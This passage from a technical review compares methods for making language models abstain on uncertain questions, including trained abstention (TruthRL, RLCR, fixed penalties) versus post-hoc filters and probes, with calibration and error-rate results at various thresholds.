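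One selector could serve a range of penalties. On 200 trivia questions, it answered 46% at a threshold of 0.60 but only 10% at 0.90, and it scored above zero at all six thresholds tested. In contrast, the models trained with thresholds in their prompts hardly changed how many questions they answered as the threshold changed.

On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than if it had answered no questions. Its ranking score there was 0.79, well above the original model's 0.65, so the problem is probably the conversion to a probability, which was fitted on trivia questions. The conversion has only two adjustable numbers, so a hospital could refit it on its own questions.

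Refitting the confidence estimate would mostly make the selector abstain more often, though. On a sample of 200 NQ-Open questions, 59% of the answers it released were right at a threshold of 0.65, 64% at 0.85 and 62% at 0.90, so raising the threshold barely improved accuracy. Corrected confidence would be roughly 60% even for the answers that originally scored highest, and at any threshold above that the best policy would be to abstain.

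Strict grading may explain some of this loss. After Terven and colleagues corrected the answers they had reviewed, the selector's loss on NQ-Open shrank to 0.4 points (interval −1.5 to +0.6). The selector may therefore do about as well there as always abstaining, but the results don't show that it does better.

### Better answers or better selection

Training a model to abstain also changes its answers, so it is hard to tell whether the model chooses what to withhold any better than a filter does. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects. At equal coverage, a method can have a lower error rate only because it gets more questions right to begin with or because it withholds a larger share of its wrong answers.

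Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and let v be coverage. The error rate among the answers given is

r₀/v − (gain in answering) − ((1 − v)/v) × (precision of withholding).

The gain in answering is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. The precision of withholding is the share of questions left unanswered that the starting model would have got wrong.

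The researchers compared TruthRL (Wei and colleagues' method with λ = 1) with a filter applied to the same starting model. The filter sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how scattered they were. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, both methods answered 73% of questions. TruthRL got 16.2% of its answers wrong and the filter 22.1%. The precision of withholding was almost identical, at 86% for TruthRL and 87% for the filter, so TruthRL's whole advantage came from better answers.

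The same pattern held on average across three models and three sets of factual questions. Precision was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the filter. With a cruder filter, based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, precision was only 59%. A comparison with only the cruder filter would have suggested that abstention training teaches a model to identify the questions it can't answer reliably.

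If better answers explain the gap, a developer could get them from ordinary accuracy training and add the filter afterward. The researchers tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. The table shows the average error rate among the answers given. In each row, the filters are set to match the coverage of the method named there.

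| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Probe on the starting model | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, λ = 0.33 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, λ = 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, λ = 3 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining as it trains | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small and uneven. Accuracy training plus the probe had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was ahead by an average of 5 points on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, but slightly behind on the other two models. These results suggest that a filter can match abstention training while letting the developer change the threshold.

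That freedom matters a lot because changing the penalty hardly changed TruthRL's behavior. Tripling the penalty λ or cutting it to a third moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In a separate set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B, raising λ from 0 to about 0.05 cut coverage sharply, but raising it further to 1 made little difference.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made the model's own signs of doubt less reliable, especially in the Llama model. The probe held up better because it was refitted after training. A filter based on a confidence estimate therefore needs a new estimate each time the model is updated.

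These comparisons test only how well a filter ranks answers. The researchers set each threshold to reach a given coverage, so the results don't show whether answers with an estimate of 91% are right 91% of the time. Good ranking also doesn't guarantee usable answers at a high penalty. When the filters let Qwen2.5-7B answer only its surest 15% of search queries, between 20% and 37% of those answers were still wrong, depending on the filter and the training. Even with the best filter, those answers would lose more points than they earned at any λ above about 4.

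### Where fixed penalties did better

Mohamadi and colleagues offer the strongest evidence for putting the penalty into training. They trained an RLCR-style model on the MATH problems, applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence at each penalty, and compared it with the five models they had trained at fixed penalties. The table gives the results for stated confidence, and the last column shows how far ahead the matching fixed-penalty model was.

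| λ | t | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Lead of the fixed-penalty model, points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 13.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.3% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 54.7% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 18.6 |

At λ = 10, the fixed-penalty model abstained on only 34% of the problems, with about the same share of wrong answers.

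Mohamadi and colleagues show that, in theory, RLCR and fixed-penalty training lead to identical decisions if the candidate answers are the same and the stated confidence is accurate. They attribute the gap between the two methods to limited model capacity. A model trained with RLCR has to learn an exact probability for every question, which is harder than learning only whether that probability is above a single threshold, as a fixed-penalty model does.

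The published rates also show what went wrong with the stated confidence. Subtracting each row from the one above it gives the accuracy of the answers in each band:

| Stated confidence | Share of problems | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | almost none | – |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | 41% | 92% |
| Above 0.91 | 45% | 94% |

Part of the problem is calibration. Answers stated at 50% to 67% were right 80% of the time, so the software should have shown them at λ = 2. Those stated at 83% to 91% were right 92% of the time, just above the 91% that λ = 10 requires. A developer could correct this by choosing thresholds from test results instead of from the formula. Keeping the 0.50 threshold at λ = 2 would recover about 3 of the 4.4 points lost, and using the 0.83 threshold at λ = 10 would recover about 6 of the 18.6.

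The remaining 12 points at λ = 10 have a different cause. The two top confidence bands contain 87% of the problems, but their accuracy differs by only two points, so the stated confidence is of little use for identifying which answers in those bands are more likely to be wrong. Adjusting the confidence values can't fix that. The model seems to have used only a few values, with almost none between 0.67 and 0.83, and such a coarse scale would make stronger and weaker answers hard to separate.

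Used unchanged at every penalty, the model trained at λ = 1 would have scored higher on these problems than the stated-confidence model at all the nonzero penalties (λ = 1, 2, 5 and 10), even when the stated-confidence model used the better thresholds.

It's harder to say whether the fixed-penalty models also gave better answers. The stated-confidence model was as accurate as the model trained at λ = 0 when both answered every problem, so it was no weaker at mathematics. If it had answered only as many problems as the λ = 10 model did, it would have given roughly four wrong answers per hundred problems, compared with fewer than three for the λ = 10 model. The λ = 10 model could have been better at choosing which problems to answer, or it could have solved a few more of the ones it chose. A full comparison would need the answers it would have given to the problems it declined, and the published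 results don't include them.

This result comes from one training run with one kind of estimate, and other results suggest the opposite. The smaller model in He et al. scored higher with stated confidence than with a threshold in the prompt. The filters that matched TruthRL used internal activations and how much the model's answers varied, both of which give much finer scores than a number the model writes down. One test would be to fit a probe to the λ = 0 model on MATH and compare it with the λ = 10 model. If the probe did as well, the stated numbers would be at fault, and the case for a separate model at each penalty would be much weaker.

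### At a threshold of 99%

At t = 0.99, λ is 99, so small errors in the confidence estimate have a large effect on the expected score. The experiments offer little evidence about thresholds this high. Mohamadi and colleagues stopped at 0.91, and Terven and colleagues at 0.95. Wu and colleagues raised the threshold to 1, where no wrong answers remained, but they used only 100 problems, too few to show whether the answers released at 0.99 are right 99% of the time.

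At this threshold, an answer with a 99.5% chance of being right gains about half a point on average, and one with a 98% chance loses one point. Wu and colleagues' best model had a calibration error of about 3 percentage points on its best test. If it were overconfident by that much near the top of the scale, an answer stated at 99.5% would have a 96.5% chance of being right and would lose 2.5 points on average. At λ = 1, an answer overstated by the same amount near the threshold would lose only a few hundredths of a point.

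Training with the squared-error reward does little to prevent such errors. Stating 99.5% instead of 98% lowers that reward by about 0.0001. A reward weighted toward high thresholds gives a stronger signal, but the model has to learn from the rare occasions when it is nearly certain of an answer and wrong.

Grading errors are easier to correct with a separate estimate than with a penalty in training. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, an estimator trained on its grades will give about 95% for an answer that is certain to be right, and the software will hide every answer at t = 0.99. The hospital can fix this by carefully grading a smaller set of answers and using them to refit the conversion from the estimator's output to a probability. A model that learned to abstain because of the same grading errors would need to be retrained.

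Combining abstention training with a probe might also help at high penalties. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* adds a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training to withhold some of the answers the model still gives. At low coverage, this matched and sometimes beat accuracy training plus a probe on two of the three question sets. The probe can't raise coverage again for the quiz, because the model has no answer to show where it has already abstained.

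Whichever estimate the hospital uses, checking it at this level takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that at most 1% of the released answers are wrong, the hospital needs 299 released answers in a row without an error. At a threshold of only 0.95, Terven and colleagues' selector released answers to 1.3% of the trivia questions. If the hospital released the same share at 0.99, it would need about 23,000 questions to get 299 answers.
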